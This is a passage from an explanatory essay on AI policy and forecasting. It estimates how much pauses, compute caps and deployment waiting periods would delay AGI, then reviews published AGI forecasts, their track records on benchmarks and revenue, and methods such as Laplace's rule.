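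A full halt would delay AGI by at least the 12 months in the table if everything restarted immediately. The delay could be longer, because chip factories and research teams would need time to return to their previous pace. A treaty meant to delay AGI by ten years would have to restrict hardware as well as algorithms, because at these growth rates a pause on algorithms alone would need to last almost 25 years.

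### What the smaller proposals would achieve

The AI Futures Project has used its own model to estimate the effects of several less drastic measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
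| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Using no more than 15% of compute to improve capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year before the intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic continues other research and keeps getting new chips. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even an effect of one week would be much smaller than the six-week delay. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. These estimates are the middle of wide ranges, and they come from a group whose August forecasts missed the speed-up METR reported in November. The ranking of the measures by effect is probably more reliable than the exact delays.

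Two of the group's members compare the larger measures in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). They think a limit on research compute slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting benefits. Ideally they would use both, but they slightly prefer the limit unless the waiting period were much easier to get adopted. Larsen and Dean think even a one-year delay is not enough and want governments to use the delay to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.

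### Does catching up make a pause harmful?

Critics of pauses worry about what happens when companies start using the chips that accumulated during a pause, known as a compute overhang. In the example above, companies could make about seven months' worth of progress in a single training run. Without a pause, they might have released several models over those seven months, and people could have found problems in the weaker ones before anyone built the strongest.

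Supporters of a pause reply that AI would still reach every level of capability later than it otherwise would. When the pause ended, companies could use five times the original effective compute, but without a pause they would already be using 15 times the original. The extra chips would shorten the delay but not eliminate it. Safety researchers would also have had a year to prepare.

This reply is right about the dates, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about sudden jumps. Whether the year helps depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models. If they can find and fix most of the important flaws in those models, a larger jump afterwards may be worth it. But if the dangerous flaws appear only in more capable models, researchers won't find them during the year and will have less time to study them afterwards.

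Governments could reduce the jump by limiting how much more compute each new model may use after a pause. This would extend the slowdown and require inspections to continue. Governments also need to lift limits on research compute gradually. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that went straight from 15% back to 64% would more than quadruple the compute it used to improve capabilities.

Restricting chip production during the pause would leave companies less hardware to catch up with afterwards, but it would make cheating more rewarding. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage while legal data centres had millions, but could put its owner ahead of everyone else if a treaty had dismantled most of those data centres.

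## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

A one-year pause matters far more if AGI is three years away than if it is thirty. Published forecasts span an even wider range, partly because forecasters define AGI differently and partly because some assume that nobody will pause.

### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round of a survey that began in 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the results. Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who registers, and Longterm Wiki keeps a dated copy of its main AGI question. Samotsvety (2023) gives a small forecasting team's estimate. State of AI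 Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Sample | Forecast | Does it allow for a pause or a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | At least 264 people, including superforecasters | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Both |
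| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Both |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 researchers | 50% by 2042 | A plateau, but probably not a pause |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | A general AI system, including robotics | About 1,800 forecasters | September 2032 | Both |
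| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes a very demanding Turing test | 8 forecasters | 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041 | Both |
| State of AI Report, autumn 2026 | Not defined | The report's own team | 2027 | Neither is mentioned |

The institute's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and 50% by about 2057. These figures are rough, because multiplying medians doesn't give exactly what a typical panelist believes. The question also requires most of the panel to agree, which could take years if people are still arguing about definitions.

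The AI Impacts date for machines that do every task better than people has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042. However, respondents' date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because such machines could do every task in every job, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Only 10% of the people it invited replied, and they probably included too few staff of leading AI companies, which now publish less. The respondents answered in December 2024, almost two years before the results came out.

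*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes an earlier round that asked people to assume that "science continues undisrupted". That assumption presumably rules out a treaty banning large training runs, but not a technical plateau.

Samotsvety's estimate is older still and predates GPT-4. In its test for AGI, judges try hard to expose the AI, which competes against people in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The team discussed both a slowdown and a war over Taiwan. It put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% and thought AGI by then was about 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded the island, which would raise the chance to about 37%.

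Metaculus' estimate barely moved after March. By late July it was October 2032.

A newer survey found much more optimism. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, but 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Because these shares total more than 100%, at least 18% of the researchers must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Someone can therefore consider current methods inadequate without expecting a long plateau. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 15.7% of those surveyed wanted a temporary pause, which is different from predicting one.

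### How the three paths combine

Forecasters can give the same probability of AGI by 2030 while holding very different beliefs about acceleration, a pause and a plateau.

| Path | Chance of this path | Chance of AGI by 2030 on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Pause | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Plateau | 35% | 5% | 1.75% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **About 31%** |

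If we rule out a pause and keep the other two paths in the same proportion, the total rises only to 34% (25.75 ÷ 75). That assumes a pause is as likely to replace a plateau as to replace acceleration. But governments are much more likely to stop AI development when it is advancing quickly. If every pause would have interrupted acceleration, ruling out a pause raises the weight of acceleration to 65% and the total to 41%.

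Now suppose a second forecaster gives acceleration 35%, a pause 45% and a plateau 20%. Her total is also 31%. But if she rules out a pause and keeps the proportions, her total becomes 40%, compared with 34% for the first forecaster. We can't tell from the shared 31% that she has much more confidence in the technology and expects politics to get in the way. (A real forecast would also need a path for steady progress, which the example leaves out.)

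Few published forecasts separate these paths. *Updating my AI timelines* comes close. It gives a fairly late date after allowing for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong. Without those allowances, it would have weakly favored transformative AI before 2039. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown, so comparing them directly with Metaculus exaggerates the disagreement about technology.

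### Predictions that were too early

The researchers who founded the field of artificial intelligence in the summer of 1956 thought a computer would reach human-level intelligence by 1980 or 1985, which was at least four decades too early. Brinkman and Grudin attribute the error to the researchers' idea of intelligence as orderly problem-solving, which made human intelligence look simpler than it is.

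Today's company leaders have also expected advances too early, but by much less. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. In 2025, he predicted that the leading AI companies' annualized revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he now thinks that may have been too high. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of roughly $120 billion in the autumn.

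The State of AI Report has made predictions every year since 2018, and its team has graded 69 of them: 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Some of the wrong predictions were just too early. For example, the report predicted in 2021 that Anthropic would become a third centre of AGI research within a year, and the team graded this "Not yet" in 2022. The State of AI Report (2026) accepts that a prediction with a deadline should fail if it comes true late. "AGI 2027." can also fail by that standard, but people may disagree about whether it has because it doesn't define AGI.

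The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027, and that prediction is still open. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

### Predictions that were too late

In 2022, Yann LeCun said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. As 80,000 Hours points out, within months GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency, and GPT-4 later answered it easily.

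Forecasters made their largest recent errors about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. OpenAI's model appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet fully validated the result. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen, so this forecast alone doesn't make him a bad forecaster, but he missed in the same direction on other questions.

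One of those was FrontierMath. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Todd predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Most of the panel had predicted even lower scores. Todd also predicted a score of 23% at the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

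The panel's forecasts of AI use were more accurate. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

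Todd's scoring tends to find more underestimates than overestimates, a bias he can't entirely avoid because he published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had two months to run. If someone predicted a score of 32% for December and AI reached 94% in September, we already know that the forecast was too low, but we can't be sure that a forecast is too high until the deadline. This bias doesn't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but the overall balance might look less one-sided in January.

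The panel's forecast of time horizons could have the same problem. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, which is five and a half months if horizons double every four months, or under ten if they double every seven. At either rate, AI would reach eight hours by early 2027, though METR may not be able to confirm it with its current tests.

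After nine months of such surprises, the panel changed its long-term view only slightly. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They may have been too slow to change their minds, or they may have thought mathematics scores were weak evidence of how much AI will affect society.

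### A group that predicted benchmarks well

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a monthly newsletter. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Around the start of 2025, the respondents forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of the year.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
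|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

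These forecasters were close on most benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and much too low on revenue. They started from a revenue figure that was several months old, which explains some of the error. But even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

They did far better on FrontierMath than Todd, who forecast a lower score for a date a year later. Epoch AI found that members of the group who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that people who expect AGI soon understand AI better.

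### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it gives many numerical predictions with dates. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, Observer reports. By August their estimate was 70–90%, which Todd considers one of the better forecasting records.

If the scenario reaches superintelligence in October 2027, 30 months after its publication in April 2025, then progress at two-thirds of its pace would take 45 months and get there in January 2029. Progress at 90% of its pace would get there in January 2028. But most of the scenario's acceleration comes near the end, so being nearly on schedule in the early part is weak evidence about whether the later part will happen at all.

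The average also combines predictions that were too slow with others that were too fast. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. At the first grading, company valuations had grown at only 44% of the predicted pace, but a member of the grading team later wrote on Second Thoughts that they were about back on trend.

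The scenario was too optimistic about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this was mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. They now estimate that AI was helping researchers about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it was when the story began. This is a serious error because the scenario depends on the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research. They found that computing power had grown mostly on schedule, but doubted that any company had yet done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5.

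Other parts of the scenario are harder to grade. A reader of the LessWrong version of Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment pointed out that benchmark results and revenue can be measured, while a claim that a model is "aligned" may be impossible to check until something goes wrong.

In the winter, the authors moved their own AGI dates later, and in November they moved them much earlier. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but large moves in opposite directions within a year suggest that any one of their dates deserves little weight.

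### Seventy years of history or two years of data

People who accept every result above can still disagree about whether AGI is close. Some may doubt it because hopes for it have been disappointed for seventy years, while others may extend the trends since 2024 and expect it within a few years.

Laplace's rule, to which some of Samotsvety's forecasters gave weight, turns the long history into a probability. If something has failed to happen in n attempts and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next m attempts is:

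m / (n + m + 1)

If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, n is 70. The chance of AGI in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is then 4/75, or about 5%.

The answer changes a lot if we count something other than years. If we count units of work, and researchers do as much in the next four years as in the previous 70 combined, m equals n and the rule gives about 50%. Or we could count the computation used to train the largest models. If it keeps growing fourfold a year, the next four years will use roughly 250 times as much as all previous years together, and the rule gives over 99%. That figure isn't credible, because AGI may need ideas that more computation can't supply. But the 5% from counting years assumes that a year of research in 2027 is worth no more than a year in 1960.

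The long history is the better guide if today's optimists are repeating the mistake of AI's founders, who saw programs solve orderly problems and assumed that the rest of intelligence would follow. Current AI is strongest in mathematics and programming, which are also orderly and easy to check. People who take this view should be able to name some messy, long-running work that they expect AI still to be failing at in, say, 2030, because otherwise no result could change their minds.

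Recent trends are the better guide if we know what drives them and expect the drivers to continue. The founders had no comparable measurements to extend. But trend forecasters have to choose a starting point, and Todd says he went wrong in early 2025 because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Growth in investment and research staff, which drives the recent trends, is also likely to slow, so 80,000 Hours expects either AGI by around 2030 or a significant slowdown. If that's right, recent trends can support a forecast for 2029 but are of little use for one about 2045.

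We can also extrapolate the forecasts themselves. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of experts and found that all had moved their AGI dates earlier, although it considered none of the groups especially reliable. If people can predict that the next survey will give an earlier date, the current date is probably too late, but this argument can't show by how much. AI Impacts' date moved 17 years earlier between its 2022 and 2024 surveys. If it had kept moving at that rate, the forecast date would have been the same as the current date by about the end of 2026.

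### From benchmarks to AGI

Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody's accuracy on them can be checked. Forecasters have records on other questions, usually with much shorter deadlines. Samotsvety notes that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within 12 months. Skill at those questions may carry over to a forecast for 2041, but nobody has been able to test whether it does.

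A correct benchmark forecast also doesn't show how well the benchmark measures progress toward AGI. Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expected it to take several decades. The two could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to it than Lifland does.

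Sceptics' good records have the same limitation. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including that AI agents would remain unreliable. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. But his accuracy about agents evidently didn't help him with mathematics. He had dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which turned out to be one of the few to anticipate AI's progress in mathematics in 2026.

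AGI is especially hard to predict from separate benchmarks if it must handle every occupation. Suppose each of 100 occupations has a 97% chance of being within AI's abilities by 2035. If those chances are independent, the chance that AI can do all 100 is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If one general improvement would make AI capable of all of them at once, the chance is 97%. A forecaster could estimate each occupation's chance correctly and still not know whether the chance for all of them is closer to 5% or 97%.
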